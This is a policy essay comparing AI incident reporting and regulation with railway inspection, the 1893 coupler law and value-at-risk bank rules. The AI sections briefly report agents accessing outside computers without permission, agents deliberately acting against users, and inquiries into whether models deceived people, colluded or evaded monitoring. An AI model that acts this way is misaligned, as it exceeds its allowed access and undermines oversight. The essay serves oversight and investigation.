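California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, resembles the British system before 1889. As signed in September 2025, it requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They write the framework themselves, much as Brunner would have wished, and the state can fine them for breaking it.

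The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) could break into another company's computers without the break-in counting as an incident. The 1840 act had a similar gap, since it required reports only of accidents that seriously injured somebody. Investigators learn a lot from precursors, which are minor events that share their causes with a possible serious accident. The 1878 collision was a precursor of this kind.

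A larger difference is that anyone could read a Board of Trade inspector's account of a crash, which named the company. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised summaries, once a year from 2027. Secrecy protects security details and may make companies more candid, but it also removes the public pressure that the inspectors mainly relied on to get companies to improve safety.

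*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice, calls the law a critical first step. It bases its case on a dilemma: governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed. The history of brakes illustrates this dilemma well, and SB 53 is meant to ease it by producing evidence. The guide concludes that California still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, decide how to sort incoming reports, and build its capacity to check what companies tell it. Some of the people involved have since moved to the industry, including one of the writers, now at Anthropic, and an adviser, now at OpenAI.

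Bills in Congress would extend reporting nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the summer of 2026, would require reports of critical safety incidents and create an undersecretary of commerce for AI security, according to CFO Dive. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, as well as safety incidents, to the Commerce Department, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Including capabilities and breaches comes closer to catching precursors.

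An incident report is useful only if it contains what an investigator needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes were not sufficient for understanding incidents involving agents. They wanted structured information, such as the prompts that users had given the agent. A report that an agent misbehaved, without its instructions, would help an investigator about as little as a report on Armagh that recorded only that carriages ran down a hill.

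### Investigation by invitation

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did much of the independent investigation. On 28 July it published a plan for such inquiries, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. Under the plan, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review the inquiries into the worst ones.

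METR wants an inquiry to establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. It should then look for the cause, perhaps particular training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fix would deal with it. The investigators would need full transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data, and the ability to run the same models in similar situations. Hutchinson used the same method as this last one when he tested the engine and the brake on the hill rather than rely on what the driver and guards told him about them.

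METR has had to work within the terms each company agreed to. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an inquiry into its own incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period in question, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent.

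These terms are respectable, and they may give METR deeper access to staff and transcripts than a government office could get today. But a company that dislikes METR's findings can decline to invite it next time, which no railway could do to Hutchinson. METR also sees only the companies that invite it. Its May 2026 survey of risks from AI agents drew on information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to provide, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems had been doing. Policymakers currently depend heavily on the companies' goodwill for those facts.

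Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body with a legal right to investigate AI incidents. In an article summarised in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do so. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, can subpoena evidence, and requires aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records. The AI body would open an inquiry only when an incident met clear criteria, limit the inquiry to that incident, and protect some confidential information by law. It could still bring in METR for its expertise.

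Such a body would solve the problem of access but, like the NTSB and the railway inspectors, it could only recommend changes. In aviation, the NTSB sends its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier AI, so an AI investigator could find the cause of an accident and publish the remedy, but would then have to wait, as Hutchinson did after 1878, for the company to decide whether to adopt it.

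## American railroad commissions and the coupler law of 1893

In 1869 Massachusetts set up a board of three railroad commissioners who, like the British inspectors, could investigate and publish their findings but not give orders. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who led the board for most of its first ten years, thought companies would usually give way once an impartial body had laid out the facts. After the Revere collision of 1871, the board called the managers together and pressed them to adopt better brakes and common operating rules.

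This approach suited a small state where managers, shareholders and newspaper readers were often neighbours. Midwestern farmers dealt with companies whose owners lived in New York or London, and the farmers wanted lower rates rather than better information. Adams left the board in 1879 to arbitrate between railroads that were trying to fix prices, and by 1884 he was president of the Union Pacific.

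### Who could set a railroad's rates

In the 1870s several Midwestern states began to limit what railroads could charge. People often complained that a short trip could cost more than a long one. Competition drove rates down between the big cities, and railroads made up the revenue in small towns, which usually had only one line. Maggor argues in *Escaping the Periphery* (2024) that rate regulation was meant to build up manufacturing in the West. An Iowa farmer quoted in Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025) told senators in 1886 that the railroads' policy seemed to be "to keep us producers of raw material".

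The companies replied that the states were taking their property. The Supreme Court sided with the states in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about grain warehouses that it decided alongside several railroad cases. It held that an owner who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good".

In 1886 the same court took much of this power away. The Wabash railroad had charged 25 cents per hundred pounds to carry freight to New York from Gilman, Illinois, but only 15 cents from Peoria, which is 86 miles farther away. Illinois law prohibited charging more for the shorter trip. The court ruled that only Congress could regulate a shipment that crossed state lines, even for the part of the journey inside Illinois. No federal body existed at the time to regulate these shipments.

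Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) a few months later. The act of 1887 required railroads to charge reasonable rates and publish them, and prohibited charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line under similar conditions. But the commission had to ask a court to enforce its orders, and the act left unclear whether the commission could set a new rate after rejecting an old one. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not. In another case that year, the Court held that competition at the farther town could make conditions different, which allowed much of the pricing that Congress had tried to stop.

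The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates, and its orders took effect unless a court blocked them. Many of the commission's supporters thought it had held the power to set rates since its creation nineteen years earlier. The Cato Institute's *When Law & Economics Was a Dangerous Subject* attributes the act to public pressure, but argues that the better economists of the time were right to defend most of the railroads' pricing as efficient.

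### Why no railroad changed its couplers alone

The commission had more success with safety, which the 1887 act had barely touched. Most freight cars then had link-and-pin couplers. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a slot, dropped a pin through it, and had to get his hands out before the cars met. Missing fingers were a mark of experience, according to The Henry Ford's *Link and Pin Coupler, Used by the Michigan Central Railroad, 1850-1900*. The space he had to stand in also varied between railroads. An 1879 survey of five lines, cited by the rail heritage group ORHF, found gaps of 12½ to 28 inches between the heavy buffers beside the coupler. In 1893 one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993), a history for the Federal Railroad Administration.

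Eli Janney had patented a better coupler in 1873. Its two halves locked like hooked hands when the cars bumped together, and a worker could release them from the side. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on its 13,697 freight cars. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* attributes the difference to the fact that passenger cars seldom left their own line, while railroads constantly exchanged freight cars.

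An automatic coupler protects the brakeman only if the next car has one that fits it. Suppose one railroad owns 5 per cent of the country's freight cars and refits all of them while nobody else does. If trains mix cars at random, both cars will have the new device in 0.05 × 0.05 of couplings, or one in 400. The railroad pays the whole cost, and nearly every coupling still needs a man between the cars. Even with 68 per cent of cars refitted, both cars will have the device in only 46 per cent of couplings. Real trains were less mixed than this, but the calculation shows why the benefits came late.

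Injuries also cost the companies little. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from about 1900 in which only around half of fatal accidents at work led to any compensation, which averaged about half a year's pay. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had known the risk or been partly at fault, or if a colleague's carelessness had caused the accident.

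The Master Car Builders Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars, put off choosing a standard coupler for years. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, and choosing the wrong one would have been expensive. The association began serious tests in 1885 and recommended the Janney type two years later. In 1888 the manufacturer waived part of the patent so that competitors could make couplers compatible with Janney's. This removed the technical obstacle and much of the commercial one, but fewer than a tenth of nearly a million freight cars had safety couplers that year.

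Railroads could agree on a standard without a law when the gains went to them. Over two days in 1886, southern companies moved the rails on about 13,000 miles of track to fit northern trains. The Cato Institute's *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* uses this change to argue that collusion, usually a way of raising prices, can sometimes produce a common standard. Converting the track brought through traffic to the companies, but much of the gain from better couplers went to the brakemen.

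### What Congress required

Several states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, with little effect. Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher who had seen a brakeman's hand crushed, spent years lobbying for a national law. President Benjamin Harrison signed one on 2 March 1893.

The Safety Appliance Act (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) gave interstate railroads until 1 January 1898 to use cars that coupled automatically on impact and uncoupled without anyone going between them. From that date, each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen turning hand brakes. The law did not require a particular inventor's coupler. It let the railroads' association set the standard height of the drawbar, the part that holds the coupler, and required the ICC to choose a height if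 the association failed to.

Each violation carried a $100 penalty, but the act also gave companies and workers ways to enforce it. A railroad that had fitted enough brakes could refuse cars that lacked them, so a company that was slow to fit them risked losing its connections with other railroads. If a worker was injured by unlawful equipment and sued, the court could not rule that he had accepted the danger by staying in the job.

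By mid-1898 only 68 per cent of cars had safety couplers. The act allowed the ICC to grant extensions, and the commission moved the deadline to January 1900 and then to August of that year. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) treats the delay as proof of the industry's power. The companies pressed for more time, but they also had to refit around a million cars during a depression that bankrupted many of them.

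Even with automatic couplers on every car, workers were still at risk when different makes would not lock together. In August 1900 a brakeman named Johnson lost a hand while trying to join a locomotive to a dining car that had an incompatible automatic coupler. A lower court thought this equipment satisfied the law. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in 1904, because workers still had to go between the cars if the couplers could not couple with each other.

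### Deaths and injuries after 1893

McDonald reproduces yearly figures for trainmen hurt while coupling and uncoupling cars. The rates below are those figures divided by the number of trainmen.

| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 1,000 | Injuries per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
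| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The biggest fall in deaths, 42 per cent between 1893 and 1894, came before the law required any new couplers, so the coupler deadline cannot explain it. Some companies were already fitting them, but the depression probably mattered more, since it reduced traffic and the newest, least experienced men tend to lose their jobs first. American Heritage's *Lorenzo Coffin* credits the act with a 60 per cent fall in trainmen's casualties within a year, but the official figures show a 37 per cent fall for coupling accidents, and the act cannot have caused most of that fall.

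The injury figures are better evidence that the law worked. The injury rate fell by more than 40 per cent between 1900 and 1901, just as the last extension ran out, while traffic was growing. The rise in deaths by 1904 is harder to interpret. Men may have gone back between the cars because couplers were worn, and according to a trade journal McDonald cites, fuller reporting was hiding some of the improvement.

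Britain is a rough comparison because it did not require automatic couplers. Aldrich's figures show British coupling deaths falling 21 per cent, from 0.94 per thousand trainmen in 1889 to 0.74 in 1901. The American rate fell 55 per cent, from 1.73 to 0.78. If it had fallen by only 21 per cent, about 120 more American trainmen would have died in 1901. That estimate rests on two years and two somewhat different workforces, and some of those lives would have been saved without the law because some companies would have changed their couplers anyway. Aldrich points out that the new equipment also raised productivity. But European railways suggest that adoption was far from inevitable. Inventing Europe's *Safety first?* says a European railway association began studying automatic couplers in 1882 and had more than two thousand types to consider before the First World War. European railways still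 coupled most freight wagons by hand in the early 2020s.

The act did much less for trainmen's safety overall. Deaths from coupling and braking together fell by about 2.2 per thousand between 1889 and 1901, but deaths from all causes fell by only 1.2, so other dangers must have grown. Aldrich credits the later, general improvement more to laws that made accidents expensive. After the federal employers' liability act of 1908, the cost of a death to a railroad rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000, and employee death rates declined steadily after 1910.

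### Did the railroads want regulation?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad executives were the most important advocates of federal control. They had tried to end price wars by forming pools to divide traffic or revenue, but members cheated and courts would not enforce the agreements. Large shippers also demanded secret rebates. A federal commission could stop both the price wars and the rebates, and protect companies from hostile state legislatures. The Elkins Act of 1903 fits his argument well, because it punished rebates and the Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft it.

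The act of 1887 does not fit well with the view that the railroads got the regulation they wanted, because it banned the pools that many executives wanted the government to legalise. Railroads then spent a decade fighting the new Interstate Commerce Commission in court. In 1892 the president of one large railroad wanted to get rid of the commission, and his lawyer, Richard Olney, advised him to leave it alone. Olney thought it satisfied the public demand for supervision while doing very little, and that it would come to see things the railroads' way as it grew older. His letter is often quoted as evidence of capture, but it also shows that a leading executive wanted the commission gone. After 1910 the commission refused or reduced several general rate increases, which is hard to explain if the industry controlled it.

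Some companies could still benefit from a law they had not asked for. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* examines the short-haul clause and finds, partly from movements in share prices, that it helped both local shippers and some railroads. If a railroad charges $24 for both a long haul and a shorter one on the same route, the clause prevents it from cutting the long-haul rate to $15 to win a rival's customers unless it gives its local customers the same $9 reduction. This made price wars more expensive to start, which gave the railroads some of the stability that their pools had failed to provide, while farmers got fairer local rates.

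Kolko's argument is strongest when applied to particular rules rather than to regulation in general. Conflicting state laws on couplers gave companies a reason to accept one national standard. McDonald writes that by 1891 almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done. Meanwhile, railroad lobbyists were warning Congress that the reforms would bankrupt the industry.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler developed the idea of capture into a general theory that industries seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule transfers $50 million from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses 50 cents and each firm gains $10 million, so only the firms will pay for lobbyists. The theory explains a lot, but the railroads' customers included organised farmers and merchants who had much at stake, and they defeated the railroads several times.

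Samuel Huntington had described a slower process in "The Marasmus of the ICC" (1952), named after a wasting disease. He argued that an agency needs political allies to keep its powers. Farmers, shippers and reforming presidents had supported the commission in its early years, but after the First World War they lost interest, and the railroads became its most dependable allies. They praised it and defended its independence, and it favoured them over truck and barge companies without needing to be bribed.

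This account explains the commission's treatment of trucks better than it explains what became of the railroads. Several large railroads were bankrupt by the 1970s, and many had let their track decay. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours deregulation, attribute about 89 per cent of the fall in the accident rate between 1978 and 2013 to the Staggers Act of 1980, which let railroads set most of their own rates. That figure seems high for one statute, but financially healthier railroads could afford better track. Although the commission had depended on the railroads, it served them poorly because it protected their old business when they needed to change it.

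### A new AI agency or the existing ones

Congress faces a similar choice about who should be responsible for AI. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for a new expert agency. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when a government stretches old laws to cover new technologies. Their example is the export-control order against Anthropic, which served the purpose of a safety law. The agency would enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as safety testing and transparency.

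In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a cabinet-level department with more drastic powers and a board of expert advisers. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Advanced development would stop until the department had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

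The pause would reverse an incentive that hurt the ICC. Railroads gained from every year they spent in court, because the commission's orders had little force until a judge upheld them. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, AI companies could not resume work until the rules were in place, so they would want the agency to finish quickly. They might also press it to accept weak rules.

Those who prefer existing agencies point out that many already have relevant powers. The AI Now Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive AI products and that the Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on AI in medical devices. A new agency would have to divide jurisdiction with all of them. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that AI will be too pervasive for one dedicated agency, and that governments should regulate a technology's effects, not the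 technology itself. As a precedent, it says Americans regulated railroad rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches. But the Safety Appliance Act protected workers by regulating couplers and brakes, since nobody could make the job safe without changing the equipment.

Existing agencies can also decide that a new problem lies outside their rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach. The strongest argument for a new body is that a bank regulator, though well placed to judge a lending model, has no obvious reason to check whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon.

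The coupler law also shows the value of having an agency in place early. The ICC's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, had shown how dangerous coupling was, and in 1893 Congress could give the new duties to the commission's existing staff. The commission's defeats over rates suggest that Congress should spell out an AI agency's powers. This has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a dilemma that goes back to 1887: governments need experts to oversee complex technology, but expertise makes decisions harder for courts and the public to check. The paper adds that the procedures meant to help have made agencies slower and harder to understand.

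Huntington's account is relevant to how broad the agency should be. A body that oversaw only a few frontier companies would deal mostly with them and look to them for information and perhaps political support. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that company-sponsored briefings already fill gaps in Congress's technical knowledge. The wider agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart want would also have consumers, privacy groups and smaller competitors watching it. That might keep it independent for longer, but it would also have more work and more opponents.

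### Safeguards that resemble couplers

An AI safeguard resembles the automatic coupler if a company gains little from adopting it alone but everyone gains once it is universal. Identification for AI agents is probably the closest match. An agent that moves money or books travel has to deal with other companies' systems, much as a freight car had to run in other companies' trains. If agents carried secure credentials showing who built them and who was using them, a bank could refuse agents without one and report misbehaviour to someone who could stop it. But while few agents carry credentials, few banks will build a system to check them, so developers have little reason to issue them. Labels on AI-generated images face the same problem, because viewers can infer very little from a missing label if half the image generators don't add one.

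Companies may also say they would accept safety testing before release if their competitors did, but they would still have a reason to skip it. Once most cars had automatic couplers, a railroad had no reason to go back to the link and pin, which was slower and no longer matched other companies' cars. An AI company that skips two months of testing while its competitors comply can reach the market two months ahead of them. A testing law would therefore need inspectors and penalties for as long as it lasted, while an identification standard might largely enforce itself once enough companies used it.

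Congress could reuse two parts of the 1893 act for identifying AI agents. It could give the industry a deadline to agree on a technical standard and have an agency choose one if the companies failed. It could also confirm that banks, cloud providers and websites may lawfully turn away agents that do not comply, as railroads could turn away cars without brakes. Neither measure would do much to stop a criminal who uses a downloaded model to break into computers, because such an attacker does not ask permission to connect.

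## Value at risk and the rules for bank capital

The danger in a bank's trading positions is harder to inspect than a freight car's automatic coupler, which an inspector could check for by looking. By the late 1980s a large bank might hold bonds, currencies, shares and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) in a dozen offices, and each desk described its risk in its own terms. Bond traders knew what they would lose if interest rates rose slightly, and options traders knew what they would lose if a share price moved. Nobody could add these figures up or say whether one desk's bets offset another's.

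Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of JP Morgan, wanted to know each afternoon how much the whole bank might lose by the next day. His staff answered with the 4.15 report, named after the time it reached him. They used past prices to estimate how much the value of each holding tended to move and how closely the holdings moved together, and combined the results into one sum of money, the value at risk. The total depends heavily on how closely the holdings move together. If two desks each have a value at risk of $2 million, the figure for both is about $2.8 million when their results are unrelated and $4 million when they always win and lose together. JP Morgan published its method in 1994 under the name RiskMetrics, and other banks adopted it.

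The Basel Committee is where central banks and supervisors agree standards that countries then write into law. In 1988 it set a minimum for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors suffer. The minimum allowed for borrowers who failed to repay but not for falling market prices. In 1993 the committee proposed a fixed capital requirement for each type of trading position. Banks objected that the proposal gave them too little credit for positions that offset one another, and that they would have to run a crude system alongside the better one they already had.

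The committee largely accepted this. Its amendment of January 1996 let a bank use its own value-at-risk model, if its supervisor approved it, to calculate the capital it had to hold against its trading. This was a reasonable division of labour, because the banks understood their positions better than any official did. It also let a bank hold less capital if its model produced a lower number.

### From a daily loss to a capital requirement

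Let L be the loss on a portfolio over a chosen period. The value at risk at a confidence level α is the smallest amount ℓ for which the chance of a larger loss is no more than 1 − α:

VaR(α) = min { ℓ : P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α }

A bank should lose more than its 99 per cent value at risk on only one trading day in a hundred. The definition does not limit the size of the loss on that day.

Suppose a bank holds a $100 million portfolio whose daily returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or $1 million. On a bell curve, 1 per cent of outcomes lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the average, so the one-day value at risk is 2.326 × $1 million, or about $2.33 million.

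The 1996 rules assumed that a bank might need ten days to get out of its positions. If each day's return is independent of the last, the variances add, so the standard deviation over ten days is √10, or about 3.16, times the daily one. That makes the ten-day value at risk about $7.4 million. The bank then multiplied this figure by at least three to allow for errors in the model, which gives a requirement of about $22 million. In practice, the bank had to hold the larger of the previous day's figure and the multiplier times the average figure over the past sixty days.

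### Counting the bad days

Supervisors backtested the models by counting the days in the last 250 trading days, roughly a year, on which the bank had lost more than its one-day value at risk. Up to four such days raised no concern. Five to nine brought scrutiny and usually a higher multiplier, starting at 3.4. If there were ten or more, supervisors presumed that the model was faulty and raised the multiplier to 4.

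A correct model should produce 2.5 bad days a year on average, but chance moves the count around. If each day independently has a probability p of being bad, the probability of exactly k bad days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The table compares a correct model, with p at 1 per cent, and one that fails twice as often as it should.

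| Bad days in 250 | Correct model (p = 1%) | Faulty model (p = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Four or fewer | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Five or more | 10.8% | 56.1% |

So a correct model comes under scrutiny in about 11 per cent of years, while a model with double the proper failure rate passes in about 44 per cent. With 1,000 days of data and a threshold of fifteen bad days, a correct model would fail about 8 per cent of the time and the faulty one would pass about 10 per cent. But collecting that much data takes four years, by which time the bank's positions and the markets will have changed.

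The higher multiplier was also a weak deterrent. If the bank in the example reported half its true value at risk, it would have about thirty bad days a year and receive the maximum multiplier of 4. Its capital requirement would still be only $14.7 million, compared with $22 million under an accurate model. The rules therefore depended on supervisors being willing to reject a bad model outright.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

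Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment firm for wealthy clients, so the Basel rules did not apply to it. Its partners included two economists who won the Nobel prize in 1997, and it managed risk in much the same way as the banks did. The fund mostly bet that the prices of similar securities would converge. The expected gain on each bet was tiny, so it borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets with less than $5 billion of its own capital.

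In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and investors everywhere moved into the safest and most easily sold assets. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had made bets in different countries that had seemed unrelated, but they lost money together. The economist Philippe Jorion later reconstructed the fund's risk management and estimated that it had planned for daily gains and losses with a standard deviation of about $45 million. On 21 August it lost about $550 million. It could not sell without pushing prices further against itself, partly because banks and other funds held the same positions and were selling too. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together fourteen financial firms, which put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a sudden collapse.

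The fund based its estimates on a period before its own borrowing and its imitators' had come under strain. It modeled market prices as independent of its own trades, even though it had become large enough to move them.

### Bank trading books, 2007 and 2008

UBS, a Swiss bank, lost about $18.7 billion in 2007 on investments tied to American mortgages. Many of these were slices of mortgage debt with the highest credit rating, whose prices had barely moved in the years covered by the data. According to the bank's 2008 report to shareholders, UBS had bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses on some of them. It treated these positions as fully hedged and counted them as zero in its value at risk, so traders could buy more without using their limit.

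UBS's backtest did eventually show that its model was underestimating risk, but by then the bank could no longer sell the positions. After years without a day when losses exceeded the value-at-risk estimate, UBS recorded 29 in 2007, all in the second half. In Britain, the Turner Review, the financial regulator's 2009 account of the crisis, criticised the industry's use of short data histories. After a calm year in the markets, measured risk falls and banks can hold larger positions with the same capital, so they are most exposed just as the calm ends.

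### JPMorgan, 2012

By 2012 Weatherstone's bank had become JPMorgan Chase. An investment office in London had built up a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, and in January the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit and adopted a new model for the office, and the office's reported value at risk dropped from $132 million to $66 million. Over the next two months the traders greatly expanded the portfolio. It eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, according to a 2013 Senate subcommittee report.

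JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the correct result is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent, but the spreadsheet would give 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent. The error probably halved the volatility the model measured. Staff had been under pressure to get a lower number, and once they had it, they had much less reason to look for a mistake.

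A market crisis played little part in JPMorgan's case. Long-Term Capital Management misjudged how markets would behave, and UBS left a large risk out of its calculation, but JPMorgan's old model had adequately indicated the risk until the bank replaced it.

### Expected shortfall and stress tests

Critics had pointed out the gap in the definition long before the crisis. Suppose a trader sells insurance that has a 0.9 per cent chance of costing the bank $50 million and otherwise costs nothing. Its 99 per cent value at risk is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent. If the trader sells two such contracts on unrelated events, the chance that at least one pays out is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8 per cent, so the value at risk of the pair is $50 million, even though spreading bets should normally reduce risk. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath made this objection precise in a 1999 paper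 on what a sound risk measure must do.

Expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent is the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes. For one of the insurance contracts, those outcomes consist of a 0.9 per cent chance of losing $50 million and a 1.6 per cent chance of losing nothing, so the expected shortfall is (0.9 ÷ 2.5) × $50 million, or $18 million. For the bell-curve portfolio, it is about $2.34 million, almost the same as the 99 per cent value at risk. The two measures differ most when rare losses are very large.

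The Basel Committee adopted expected shortfall for trading books in 2016, though several large jurisdictions then delayed the change. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days, about six trading days a year, so it depends on the losses for which there is least evidence. It is also harder to check than value at risk, because a supervisor can count the days when losses passed a threshold but can't easily tell from six bad days whether the estimated average was right. The committee kept value at risk for backtesting.

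A stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a particular event, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices, without estimating how likely that event is. In 2009 American regulators tested the nineteen largest bank groups against the same scenario and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The result depends on the scenario and on the equations used to convert it into losses. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies, had faced a statutory stress test for years, under a published model. They still met the formal capital standard in the middle of 2008, weeks before the government took them over. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in a 2015 study that the companies' regulator had left the model's equations unchanged while mortgage lending changed.

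### What the number was good for

Jorion defended value at risk in a 1997 debate with the trader Nassim Taleb, who thought it gave people false confidence. Jorion replied that it gave managers a rough idea of the normal range of gains and losses, and let them compare different desks for the first time. He said nobody had designed it to describe the worst possible outcome.

Goldman Sachs is the usual example in favour of value at risk. According to a 2009 account by the journalist Joe Nocera, several of the bank's indicators, including value at risk, suggested in December 2006 that something was slightly wrong in its mortgage business, which had lost money for ten days running. Senior managers took this as a reason to question the traders, and the discussion led them to cut the bank's exposure. But Goldman did well, and there must have been other banks where managers had similar meetings and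 kept their positions.

Tying capital requirements to value at risk gave banks reasons to adjust the figure they reported. A 2008 study by Pérignon, Deng and Wang covered 7,354 trading days at Canadian banks. Losses should have exceeded a correct 99 per cent measure on about 74 of those days, but they exceeded the banks' reported figures on only two. The banks were reporting far more risk than they ran, perhaps because exceeding the figure was embarrassing and extra capital was cheap. By contrast, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found in a 2017 study of large North American and European banks that when a bank's capital was low, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk more often in the next quarter. This suggests that banks understated their risk when capital was hardest to raise.

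A second problem arises even if every bank is honest. If the volatility in the $100 million example doubles, value at risk doubles too, and a bank at its limit has to sell half the portfolio. When many banks have similar limits, they all sell at once, prices fall further, and measured volatility rises again. The economist Jón Daníelsson argued in 2002 that a risk model therefore breaks down when regulators use it. He presented this as a corollary of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

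### Perplexity as a limit on AI

AI companies began a similar debate in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use a single measurement to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Eight days later, his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

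Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing. To test it, researchers take text it has not trained on and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

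and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better. Researchers also call the logarithm the pretraining loss.

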